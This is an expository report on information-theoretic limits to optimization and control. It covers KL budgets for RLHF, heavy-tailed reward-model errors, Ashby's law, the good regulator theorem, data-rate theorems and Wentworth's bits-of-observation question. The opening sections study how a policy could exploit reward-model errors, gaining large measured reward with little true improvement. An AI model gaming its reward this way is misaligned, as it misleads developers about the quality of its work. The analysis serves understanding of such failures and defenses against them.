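If the true rewards of a model's responses follow a normal distribution, raising their average by m standard deviations requires at least m²/2 nats of KL divergence. A budget of K nats therefore allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations, and doubling the gain takes four times the budget. Five bits are 3.47 nats, which allow a gain of at most 2.63 standard deviations. With the same budget, best-of-86 gains about 2.45 if it selects by true reward, so it is nearly optimal for raising average reward, even though it does little to make very rare events more likely.

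In practice, developers select by a reward model that has learned from limited data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much budget the data can support. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability f, and the developer sees M comparisons between pairs of responses. They proved that

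gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2fM))).

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2fM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the other responses, so nobody can do better than to pick the best of those 2fM. The researchers also constructed datasets and policies that achieve this rate up to a constant factor. With 300,000 comparisons and f = 1%, the limit stays at 4.17σ for any budget above 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.69σ.

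They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true gain grew very slowly with the amount of data, M. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and one based on log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to favor either. With accurate labels and larger reward models, the square-root version fitted significantly better. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse in every test.

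This theory explains a plateau but not a decline. Its ideal reward model predicts the average true reward given the comparisons, so extra budget can't make the result worse. The decline Gao and his colleagues observed must come from reward models that fall short of this ideal, for example by consistently overrating certain kinds of responses.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Normal distributions make extreme rewards very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL budget can fail completely when rewards are not normally distributed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They proved that if a starting model's measured rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

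The proof applies the event bound to responses with measured reward above t. To get 10 points from such responses, a policy has to produce them with probability 10/t. The table gives the divergence this requires when the starting probability is 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or 2⁻ᵗ (a light one). The last column uses the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is log₂(1 + chi-squared divergence), for the heavy-tailed case.

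| Reward threshold t | Required probability | KL, heavy tail (bits) | KL, light tail (bits) | Rényi, heavy tail (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.52 | 9.53 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.22 | 9.92 | 16.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0004 | 10.00 | 26.6 |

If reward has a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to gain the same 10 points falls towards zero as the policy shifts probability towards outputs with rarer and more extreme rewards. If those rewards come from errors and true quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the starting model can be only slightly better, even if its measured reward is enormous.

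The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also proved a reassuring result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true quality. In that case, loosening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit, provided true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit.

Kwa and his co-authors tested two publicly available reward models and found rewards consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs that one of the models scored extremely highly. Producing the best input they found 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so it couldn't rule out heavy tails. They suspect that errors in practice depend on true quality, because light-tailed errors independent of quality would not produce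 the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. They concluded that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) proposes limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence. Rényi divergence gives more weight to large increases in probability, so in the table the divergence needed to chase extreme rewards rises instead of falling. The paper proves that limiting Rényi divergence keeps average reward finite for a family of heavy tails, and that average reward also stays finite under best-of-n. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept measured reward closer to true reward than KL penalties did.

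Their family of tails doesn't include power laws such as 1/t³, but order 2 also works there because the variance is finite. With a tail of 1/t^1.5, the order-2 divergence needed for the 10 points would fall to zero as well, and only an order above 3 would prevent this. Whoever sets the budget therefore has to know roughly how heavy the tail is.

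## Proven limits on feedback control

A KL budget limits how far a policy may move from its starting point. Control theorists study a different limit, on how well a controller can hold a system steady when it has limited information about that system. Some of their theorems concern tasks whose definitions don't mention information, such as keeping a machine's position within bounds.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

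The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published an early result of this kind in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. A disturbance D hits a system, a regulator answers with a response R, and the two together fix the outcome O. Ashby's law assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so the regulator can't cancel them all by always doing the same thing. In terms of entropy, the law is

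H(O) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

If the response is known, the outcome determines the disturbance, so the two are equally uncertain: H(O|R) = H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R). Uncertainty about the outcome is at least as large when the response is unknown, so H(O) ≥ H(O|R), which proves the first inequality. The second holds because I(D;R) ≤ H(R): the response can't carry more information about the disturbance than its own entropy.

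Suppose a dial with eight positions should point to zero, but vibration pushes it forward by 0 to 7 positions with equal probability, which is 3 bits of disturbance. A regulator that can only leave the dial alone or turn it back by four positions has at most 1 bit of variety in its responses, so at least 2 bits of uncertainty about the dial's position remain. It reaches this limit by turning the dial back whenever the push was four or more, which leaves four possible positions. A regulator with eight responses can return the dial to zero every time, but only if it observes the push. If it picks a response at random, its responses have 3 bits of entropy but contain no information about the disturbance, so all 3 bits of uncertainty remain.

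### What the good regulator theorem proves

According to the abstract of Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two share a structure. The title leaves out the simplicity condition.

In their theorem, the regulator chooses its response after seeing the system's state, the state and response together fix an outcome, and success means making the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. The argument has two steps:

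1. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. If it always produced whichever of the two is more common overall, the entropy would fall. The most successful regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state.
2. Several responses may lead to that outcome. A regulator that alternates between them does no better than one that always uses the same response, so the simplest successful regulator has one response for each state.

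The "model" in Conant and Ashby's title is just this rule that assigns a response to each state. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper, because modeling a system usually means reconstructing its variables. Their regulator sees the state directly, so it doesn't have to reconstruct anything.

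The rule may also ignore the state completely. For example, a bolt keeps a door shut in any wind. Its response never changes, so it carries zero bits about the wind, yet no regulator could do better. This is consistent with Ashby's law, which only covers cases where different disturbances lead to different outcomes under a fixed response.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that the original theorem covers only regulators that aren't "unnecessarily complex". They prove another version, in which every good regulator has a model, but the model may be trivial and is part of a stance that an observer can choose to take towards a system, not a property of the system alone. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows chance to affect the outcome, which the original theorem did not. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to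 Learn* (2025) finds the original theorem of little direct use for neural networks, partly because its premises rarely hold in practice. Good performance alone therefore doesn't prove that an agent contains a detailed model of its world.

### One bit removed for each bit observed

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, dropped Ashby's assumption and allowed actions that reduce entropy by themselves, as the bolt does. Let X be the system's state before the controller acts and X′ its state afterwards. C is the state of the controller, which depends on what it observed and determines what it does. Their bound is

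H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

ΔH_open is the most entropy that open-loop control, which acts without observing the system, can remove. Each bit of information gained by observing the system raises this maximum by at most one bit.

In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, they proved the bound by treating a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop ones:

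1. After an observation has put the controller in state c, the remaining uncertainty about the system is H(X|c). The controller now carries out one fixed action, so it can remove at most ΔH_open from this. Therefore H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_open.
2. Averaging over the controller's states gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open.
3. Someone who doesn't know the controller's state is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
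4. Combining these and subtracting from H(X) gives the bound, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information I(X;C).

Their main example is the controlled-NOT, a logical operation on a single bit. The controller can either leave the bit alone or flip it. Both actions keep the two possible states distinct, so a controller that can't observe the bit can't reduce its entropy, and ΔH_open is zero. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a controller that observes it can flip it when it is 1 and leave it when it is 0, so it always ends up as 0. The controller has then observed 1 bit of information and removed 1 bit of entropy.

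If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the same rule leaves the bit at 1 in 10% of cases, so its remaining entropy is 0.469 bits. The controller has removed 0.531 bits, which is exactly the information the sensor supplied.

A controller can't always use its information. If the bit starts at 1 only 10% of the time, the same sensor supplies 0.211 bits. But when the sensor reports a 1, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so flipping it is no better than leaving it alone, and no rule based on this sensor reduces the bit's entropy.

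### How to read the open-loop term

The 2000 letter describes ΔH_open simply as the largest decrease that open-loop control can obtain. The longer paper defines it as the maximum decrease over all actions and all possible starting distributions. Step 1 of the proof relies on this definition because an observation changes the distribution that the action works on. The bound would be false if ΔH_open were calculated only from the system's actual starting distribution.

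A marble in one of four cups shows the difference. All four cups are equally likely, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty. The controller can do one of two things:

- Action A moves a marble in cup 2 to cup 1 and leaves the other cups alone.
- Action B moves a marble in cup 3 or 4 to cup 1, one in cup 1 to cup 3, and one in cup 2 to cup 4.

Without an observation, either action leaves the marble in cup 1 half the time and in cups 3 and 4 a quarter of the time each. This leaves 1.5 of the initial 2 bits of uncertainty, so open-loop control removes 0.5 bits. A controller that learns whether the marble is in the first two cups or the last two has 1 bit of information. It can choose A in the first case and B in the second, so the marble always ends up in cup 1. This removes all 2 bits of uncertainty, which is more than the 1.5 bits given by adding the open-loop reduction of 0.5 bits to the 1 bit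 of information from the observation.

The correct open-loop term is 1 bit, because action A removes 1 bit when the marble is equally likely to be in cup 1 or cup 2. The bound is then 1 + 1 = 2 bits, and the controller reaches it. But 1 bit of observation let the controller remove 1.5 bits more than it could have removed without observing, from the same start. The slogan "one bit per bit" is exact when no action can reduce entropy and some action preserves it, as with the controlled-NOT. In other cases, the controller can gain more bits than it observes.

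### Low entropy and good outcomes

The bound limits how predictable a controller can make a system, whether or not anyone wants the result. If the controller of the single bit reverses its rule, it flips every 0 and leaves every 1 unchanged. It still removes 1 bit of entropy, but the bit always ends up at 1. A thermostat that holds a room at exactly 35°C leaves the temperature with less entropy than one that lets it wander between 19°C and 22°C, but most people would prefer the second.

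Touchette and Lloyd described the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite of control and wrote that controlling a system takes more than that. In the longer paper, they added that other applications may call for a different criterion, such as distance from a target or energy consumption.

In some physical systems, entropy matters in itself. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that observes the molecules of a gas and uses what it learns to reduce the gas's entropy. For a system in contact with a heat reservoir at temperature T, each bit of entropy removed corresponds to k_B T ln 2 of heat (about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The bound therefore limits the extra heat a feedback controller can extract in each cycle.

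The formula covers a single action. When a controller acts repeatedly, its observations may overlap, and only new information reduces the entropy further, as Cao and Feito (2012) explain in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*. For example, measuring the same unchanged bit twice gives 1 bit in total. They also describe bounds on power and particle flow for a device that moves microscopic particles by switching a force on and off. The extra power that feedback can provide is at most proportional to the information per measurement, and the extra flow is at most proportional to the square root of that information.

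Repeated control becomes harder if the system creates new uncertainty between observations. In the longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 trajectories of a chaotic system. At one setting, uncertainty about the system's position grew by a factor of about 1.5 per step, or 0.59 bits, and no available action could stop this growth. The open-loop term was therefore negative, and the controller needed at least 0.59 bits per step to keep the entropy from rising. To hold the system within a given interval, the controller had to measure the position to within about two thirds of that interval. A sensor with fixed precision came close to this limit, but one with Gaussian noise did not.

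### The data-rate theorem

For linear systems, the idea that a controller must gain information as fast as uncertainty grows is a theorem about what control can achieve. Consider a system whose state is a single number x. At each step, x is multiplied by λ, the controller adds a correction, and a small unknown disturbance shifts x up or down. If λ is greater than 1, the system is unstable because any uncorrected error grows exponentially. A sensor measures x but can send the controller only R bits per step.

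Suppose the controller knows that x lies in an interval of width Δ, and the disturbance can take any value in an interval of width 1. Multiplying x by λ widens its interval to λΔ. An R-bit message can distinguish 2^R equal parts of that interval, which reduces the width to λΔ/2^R. The next disturbance then adds 1 to the width. The table shows the result for λ = 4.

| Bits per step | Width at the next step | Long-run width |
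|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2Δ + 1 | grows exponentially |
| 2 | Δ + 1 | grows by 1 each step |
| 3 | Δ/2 + 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Δ/4 + 1 | 1.33 |
| 8 | Δ/64 + 1 | 1.02 |

The controller needs more than log₂4 = 2 bits per step. In a system with several variables, the eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks along its natural directions. The data-rate theorem says that a controller can stabilize such a system only if

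R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, summed over the eigenvalues with magnitude greater than 1.

For eigenvalues of 4, 2 and 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 1 = 3 bits per step. The eigenvalue of 0.5 requires no bits, because errors in that direction shrink on their own. *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels* (2012) notes that any rate above the threshold is enough when the designer knows the system exactly. Fractional rates are possible because the sensor can send more bits at some steps than at others.

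Like Kelly's result on betting, the theorem concerns a task defined without reference to information, and it includes both a converse and an achievability result. It therefore meets all three tests from the beginning of this report.

Even a very crude controller can satisfy this condition. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* (Sahai and Mitter, 2006) gives an example with λ = 1.5, for which the threshold is 0.585 bits per step. The sensor sends 1 bit per step, the sign of x, and the controller subtracts 1.5 if x is positive and adds 1.5 otherwise. If x is between 0 and 2, multiplying by 1.5 puts it between 0 and 3, and the correction then puts it between −1.5 and 1.5. A disturbance of up to 0.5 in either direction leaves it between −2 and 2. The same holds for negative x, so a state that starts in this range never leaves it.

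The threshold has an exception. If λ is 4 but every disturbance is exactly +1 or −1, and the controller knows the starting state, 1 bit per step is enough. The sensor only has to report which of the two disturbances occurred, and the controller can calculate the rest. The converse requires a source of uncertainty rich enough to use up the available bits, such as a disturbance that can take any value within its range.

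*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes versions of the theorem for noisy and nonlinear systems. The minimum rate needed to stabilize a nonlinear system at an equilibrium depends on the eigenvalues of its linear approximation there. Keeping the system within a larger region, or stabilizing it from any starting point, is a fundamentally different problem, although similar methods handle all three problems for linear systems.

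### When Shannon capacity is not enough

The results so far assume that every bit reaches the controller intact. Sahai and Mitter showed that when the channel is noisy, a Shannon capacity greater than the sum of the logarithms is necessary in general but not sufficient.

The counterexample again has λ = 1.5. The channel carries a real number with perfect precision half the time and loses it the other half. Its Shannon capacity is infinite because real numbers have unlimited decimal places. The best strategy is for the sensor to send x and for the controller to cancel it completely whenever it arrives, leaving only the latest disturbance. While messages are lost, an old disturbance grows by a factor of 1.5 per step.

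| Losses in a row | Probability | Growth of a disturbance | Probability × growth | Probability × growth squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 58 | 0.056 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 3,325 | 0.0032 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 638 million | 0.0000006 | 361 |

Long runs of losses are rare, but as a run gets longer, the squared error grows faster than the run's probability shrinks. The average squared error therefore increases without limit, although the average size of the error stays bounded. No single capacity can determine whether the channel is good enough, because that depends on which average the designer cares about.

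Observing a system that someone else has already stabilized is much easier than stabilizing it. If an observer receives reports of x over the same unreliable channel, guessing zero whenever a report is lost keeps the average squared error finite. Unlike the observer's bad guesses, a controller's bad corrections affect the next state, and the system multiplies the mistake.

Shannon's definition lets the receiver wait for a long block before decoding it, which a controller can't afford to do. Sahai and Mitter therefore defined a new quantity, anytime capacity, to suit the control task. R new bits reach the sender at every step. The receiver keeps a current best guess of all past bits and revises it as more signals arrive. The system has reliability α if the probability of any remaining error in the bits that are at least d steps old is at most

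K × 2^(−αd)

for some constant K, whatever the delay d. The anytime capacity at reliability α is the highest rate at which a code can achieve this. It is never greater than the Shannon capacity.

They proved that keeping the average of |x|^η bounded requires an anytime capacity of at least log₂λ at reliability η log₂λ. A larger η gives large errors more weight, and η = 2 corresponds to the average squared error. The required rate, log₂λ, depends only on how unstable the system is, while the required reliability also depends on how strictly the designer wants to control it.

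The proof of this converse turns a controller into a communication device. The sender simulates the unstable system and encodes a message in its disturbances. If the controller keeps the simulated system stable, its corrections must nearly cancel the effects of those disturbances, so a receiver who sees the corrections can work out the message. The receiver becomes more certain of each bit over time, because an error in an old bit would have grown into a huge difference in the state. Any channel that can be used to stabilize the system can therefore also be used for anytime communication, provided the sender can see its output.

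Sahai and Mitter proved achievability by building a controller from an anytime code. The sensor uses the code to send its measurements, and the controller corrects for its past mistakes as its estimates improve. This construction also assumes that the sensor has access to the channel's output.

The theorem explains the counterexample. The last d messages are all lost with probability 2^(−d), so no code can have a reliability above 1. Bounding the average squared error requires a reliability of 2 × 0.585 = 1.17, which is impossible, but bounding the average size of the error requires only 0.585.

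Shannon's capacity is enough if the designer only wants very large errors to be rare, without limiting any average, because the required reliability then approaches zero. It is also enough for a channel with Gaussian noise and limited power, if the sender can see the output. But if the controller's corrections have a maximum size, a long enough run of errors can push the system too far for the controller to ever bring it back. The relevant quantity is then the zero-error capacity, the highest rate at which messages get through with no errors. For the binary channel with 10% errors, this is zero, although its Shannon capacity is 0.531 bits.

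A system with several unstable directions can need different reliabilities for different parts of the message, so Part II of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* replaces the single number with a region of achievable rates for parallel message streams, each with its own reliability. *Stabilization of Linear Systems Over Gaussian Networks* (2013) gives a simpler necessary condition for networks with Gaussian noise, which compares the growth rate of uncertainty with the directed information that reaches the controller. This condition can show that a network is inadequate, but meeting it does not prove that a suitable controller exists.

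### The cost of holding a noisy system steady

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum information rate needed to stabilize a system, but not the rate needed for a particular level of precision. It also gives no useful limit for systems that would settle down by themselves, even if noise keeps pushing them away from the desired state. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that covers both cases. If a controller holds a system in a steady state, meaning that the probabilities of its states no longer change, the information rate it needs is at least the rate at which the system's entropy would start to grow if control stopped.

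The information rate here is the directed information from the system's states to the control actions, per unit of time. The proof goes through one short moment:

1. Split the moment into two parts, in which the controller first adjusts the state and the system's own dynamics then change it.
2. In a steady state, the total entropy doesn't change, so the controller must remove exactly as much as the dynamics add.
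3. The controller can remove entropy only by using information about the state. By the data-processing inequality, the dynamics can't increase the information that its past actions carry about the state. Any entropy it removes must therefore be paid for with new information.

A single noisy bit gives the simplest case. It flips at random at an average rate of once per unit of time, and a controller has to keep it at 0 for 70% of the time. If control stopped, the probability of 0 would start to fall at a rate of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Each unit of probability that moves from 0 to 1 raises the entropy by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 nats at first. The controller therefore needs at least

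0.4 × 0.847 = 0.34 nats per unit of time,

or 0.49 bits. Holding the bit at 0 for 90% of the time takes at least 1.76 nats, and 99% takes 4.50. Perfect control would require an infinite rate.

The first row of the table applies Leighton and colleagues' formula for the information rate to a controller that flips the bit only when it is wrong. The second row shows the more efficient controller that reaches the bound.

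| Controller | Flips per unit of time while the bit is 0 | Flips per unit of time while the bit is 1 | Information rate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flips a correct bit | 0 | 1.33 | 0.46 |
| Optimal | 0.43 | 2.33 | 0.34 |

The cautious and optimal controllers both keep the bit at 0 for 70% of the time. The optimal controller sometimes flips a correct bit, but makes up for it by correcting wrong ones faster. It needs less information because it only has to make flips from 1 to 0 more likely, while the cautious controller flips the bit only when the bit is certain to be 1. The optimal controller's flips look like the bit's own random flips played backwards in time.

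This time-reversed strategy reaches the bound whenever the system's dynamics are the same in every state and the controller can observe the state and act on it freely. In other systems, the bound may be unreachable. If the aim is to spread a system more widely than it would spread by itself, the bound can even be negative, which makes it uninformative.

The bound is most useful for keeping a system near a target. Leighton and co-authors considered a particle that random collisions push around a landscape shaped like a Mexican hat, with a peak in the middle and a circular valley around it. The data-rate theorem requires 2 nats per unit of time to stabilize the particle at the peak, and none to keep it at a point in the valley. The new bound limits precision at every rate. At the peak, the average squared distance from the target is at least 1.13 with 1 nat per unit of time, 1 with 2 nats,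 and 0.41 with 10. In simulations, the time-reversed strategy came close to these limits.

The bound also applies to a bacterium swimming towards food while random collisions keep turning it off course. At low information rates, the maximum speed at which it can climb the food gradient grows with the square root of the information rate, so doubling that speed requires four times the information rate. In the model, *E. coli*'s strategy of swimming straight for a while and then turning in a random direction falls well short of the limit. Some other bacteria reverse direction instead. Leighton and colleagues proved that reversing is the best strategy at low information rates for an organism that senses only how directly it is heading up the gradient, even if it can remember its past.

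## Does one bit of observation buy one bit of optimization?

Touchette and Lloyd showed that each bit a controller observes adds at most one bit to the entropy it can remove. John Wentworth asked whether the same limit applies to bits of optimization. It does if we measure optimization by comparing an agent's results with a baseline, but not if we count the outcomes the agent could choose among.

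### Losing bits over a distance

Wentworth followed *Optimization at a Distance* (2022) with a short theorem about effects that spread through a chain of steps. He measured optimization by the KL divergence D(P‖Q), where P is the distribution of results with the optimizer and Q is a reference distribution. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Tipping the box on its side and shaking it leaves the marble equally likely to be in any of the four lowest slots. The divergence is log₂(16/4), or 2 bits.

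The theorem is that this number can shrink along the chain but never grow. For two successive steps X and Y, the proof is:

1. The world turns X into Y in the same way with or without the optimizer. The divergence for the pair (X, Y) therefore equals the divergence for X alone.
2. The divergence for the pair also equals the divergence for Y plus whatever difference remains in X once Y is known. This remainder can't be negative.
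3. The divergence for Y is therefore at most the divergence for X.

This is the data-processing inequality, stated for KL divergence. If someone later knocks the box, with a 10% chance of sending the marble to a random slot, the 2 bits fall to 1.50, and a second knock reduces them to 1.18. One commenter pointed out that textbooks already prove the result as a version of the second law of thermodynamics.

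Another reader applied the theorem to a video game that accepts 10,000 on-off inputs per second. In an hour, a player can't guarantee an outcome that random inputs would produce with probability below 2^(−36,000,000). But when a player walks away, the inputs are all off, not random. Relative to that baseline, a single key press has infinite divergence, so the theorem sets no limit on what the player can achieve.

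### What an observation adds

The theorem also assumes that an action has the same effects whether the optimizer or the baseline produces it. An agent that observes its surroundings breaks this assumption, because it can adapt its actions to what it observes. In Wentworth's example, a fair coin toss sets a bit O and the agent chooses a bit A. The outcome is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't, as in the controlled-NOT.

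The baseline here is a random choice of A. An agent that always copies O gets the outcome 0 every time, which is 1 bit of optimization measured on the outcome. Its actions, taken by themselves, are exactly as random as the baseline's, so measuring optimization on the actions gives zero bits.

Treating the action and the observation together as the first step of the chain accounts for this bit. If the baseline acts independently of O, the theorem gives

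D(outcome) ≤ D(actions) + I(A;O).

Each bit of information that the actions carry about the observation therefore adds at most one bit of optimization, if optimization means divergence from a baseline.

### Wentworth's conjecture

Wentworth's question used a different count. Someone gives the agent a random goal G, written as a long string of fair bits. The agent sees O and chooses A on the basis of G and O, and then A and O together determine the probabilities of a distant outcome Y. The number of bits of optimization is the largest possible value of I(G;Y), which is how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. This is a channel capacity in which the sender can see some of the noise but the receiver can't. Wentworth conjectured that

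(capacity when the agent sees O) − (capacity when it doesn't) ≤ H(O).

In the matching example, an agent that can't see O can't influence the outcome, so its capacity is zero. An agent that sees O can choose either outcome, so its capacity is 1 bit. The gain equals the entropy of O, which is consistent with the conjecture.

Wentworth also suggested a stronger version that replaces H(O) with I(A;O) under the best strategy, but his own example refutes it. To convey 1 bit about its goal, the agent must match O for half of the goals and mismatch it for the rest. Its actions then carry no information about O, but the gain is still 1 bit.

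One can calculate the capacity of an agent that sees O by treating its policy as the channel's input. The matching example has four policies: always 0, always 1, copy O and reverse O. Wentworth derived the formula for his problem, and Shannon had found the same formula in 1958 for a sender who knows a channel's current state.

### Parity and passwords

Jafar had already described a counterexample in *Capacity with Causal and Non-Causal Side Information*, work he presented in 2005. His channel accepts any of K numbers, half even and half odd. At each use, a coin toss decides whether even or odd numbers get through, and a number of the wrong kind arrives as a blank. A forum reply to Wentworth contains nearly the same example.

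A sender who can't see the coin loses half of the numbers, so the capacity is ½ log₂K. A sender who sees it can choose to send any of the K/2 numbers that will get through, or a blank, so the capacity is log₂(K/2 + 1).

| Numbers available | Capacity without seeing the coin (bits) | Capacity when the sender sees it (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
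| 1,048,576 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 9.0 |

One observed bit almost doubles the capacity when K is large, and the gain has no upper limit.

The example that convinced Wentworth is more extreme. A random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. The agent submits a message and a guess at the password. If the guess is right, the message becomes the outcome, and otherwise the outcome is 0. An agent that knows the password can convey about a million bits. An agent that doesn't know it guesses correctly with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so its capacity is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000, or roughly 2⁻³⁰ bits, which is about a billionth of a bit. Observing the 50-bit password therefore increases the agent's capacity by about a million bits.

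The conjecture would be true if the receiver made the observation instead of the agent. Jafar proved that giving the receiver extra information can't raise capacity by more than the entropy of that information. With 1,024 numbers, showing the coin only to the receiver raises capacity from 5 to 5.5 bits. The receiver can interpret the outcome better but can't change what gets through.

Some channels also gain one bit of capacity for each bit the sender observes about the noise. *On Error Exponents of Encoder-Assisted Communication Systems* (Merhav, 2020) cites a theorem by Lapidoth and Marti about Gaussian noise. If a helper sees the noise in advance and can send the sender R bits about it per channel use, capacity rises by exactly R. When signal and noise are equally strong, one bit of help raises capacity from 0.5 to 1.5 bits. The helper uses all its bits to describe a tiny part of the noise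 very accurately, and the sender cancels that part.

### How much one observed bit can multiply

After the conjecture failed, Wentworth asked for the true limit and guessed that one observed bit could roughly double the capacity, plus a small extra term. Another participant saw no reason to expect any limit. One can derive a limit by combining Jafar's result about receivers with a forum answer's argument that an agent that can't observe O can still guess which of its M possible values it takes.

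1. An agent that can't see O picks one of the M values at random and acts as if it had observed that value. It is right with probability 1/M, and its outcomes are then distributed exactly like those of an agent that sees O.
2. If someone told the receiver whether the guess was right, the guessing agent would convey at least 1/M of the observing agent's capacity.
3. By Jafar's result, that hint is worth at most h(1/M) bits, the entropy of an event with probability 1/M. The guessing agent must therefore convey at least the amount in step 2 minus h(1/M), even if the receiver gets no hint.

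Rearranging gives

capacity with observation ≤ M × (capacity without it + h(1/M)).

For a single observed bit, M is 2 and h(1/2) is 1, so the observation can at most double the capacity and add 2 bits. Wentworth's guess was right. For the 50-bit password, the upper bound is about 1,000,051 bits, and the agent gets about a million. The extra term is necessary because a wrong guess can do harm. In the matching example, wrong guesses produce the opposite outcome as often as right guesses produce the intended one, so guessing conveys no information.

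### Worlds built like locks

One participant in the discussion thought the password example was something of a cheat. People build locks to work this way, but if the whole world worked this way, a small gesture could have enormous effects, like magic. Someone else objected that knowing which catalyst to use to make ammonia takes few bits and lets people produce a great deal of food and explosives. A reply was that this is knowledge of the world's laws, not of its current state, and that people can write laws down briefly because they are regular.

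dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, examined what else an agent needs besides the password. The model is a world made of a single string of bits that changes by reversible rules, since the basic laws of physics don't destroy information either. Some bits hold the agent's action, some its observation and some the target. Others are "fuel", meaning bits with known values that the process can use up. The simplest lock compares two bits and swaps two others if they match. With one standard kind of logic gate, this takes three operations and two bits of fuel.

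In this model, one observed bit can still unlock any number of others, but only if the rules already contain the lock and the agent knows those rules. Knowing the rules can take far more bits than the password. In a world of four million bits, specifying a position takes 22 bits, so a rule that swaps a million bits one by one, naming four positions each time, takes 88 million bits to write out. Written as a loop, the same rule takes about 108 bits.

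An agent that doesn't know all the rules also loses knowledge over time, because any unknown operation may scramble a bit it was relying on. If 1% of the operations are unknown in a world of a million bits, then by dr s's formula the agent can still rely on only 37% of the bits it knew at the start after 100 million operations.

Whoever built the lock therefore created the million bits of control, and the agent's 50-bit password determines who can use that control. Capacity can't separate these contributions, because it includes all the control that the agent's observation gives it access to.

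### Hitting one fixed target

The exchange rate is much closer to one for one when the agent has a single fixed target. Let p(o) be the probability of observing o, and let s(o) be the agent's best chance of success after observing it. The bound follows from the same forum answer about guessing:

1. An agent that sees O succeeds with probability Σ p(o)s(o), summed over all M values.
2. An agent that can't see O can bet on one value and do whatever would be best in that case. It succeeds with probability at least p(o)s(o), for whichever o it chooses.
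3. The largest of the M terms is at least 1/M of their sum. Seeing O therefore multiplies the chance of success by at most M.

The gain is at most log₂M bits. In the password example, an agent that wants one particular message to arrive succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ if it doesn't know the password and with certainty if it does, a gain of exactly 50 bits.

In the parity example, seeing the coin doesn't help if the target is one particular number. The number 6, for example, gets through half the time whether or not the sender sees the coin. If either 6 or 7 will do, seeing the coin raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%, a gain of 1 bit.

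The limit depends on how many values O can take, not on its entropy. Suppose a light is red 90% of the time and green otherwise. When it is red, the left lever works one time in nine and the right lever never does. When it is green, the right lever always works and the left lever never does. Pulling either lever without looking succeeds 10% of the time. Looking first doubles this to 20%, a gain of 1 bit, although the light's entropy is only 0.469 bits.

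Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, proved a more general result for computer security. They asked how much an attacker learns from a clue, such as the timing of someone's keystrokes, when the system's designer doesn't know which secret the attacker wants. For an observation Y of a hidden state X, they defined the leakage as the largest factor, expressed in bits, by which Y can multiply the chance of guessing any secret that depends on X. It equals

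log₂ Σ max P(y|x), with the maximum over x and the sum over y.

The same limit (the converse) applies to any score that can't be negative, including an agent's chance of reaching a target. Some task comes arbitrarily close to the limit (achievability), but it may not be the agent's own task.

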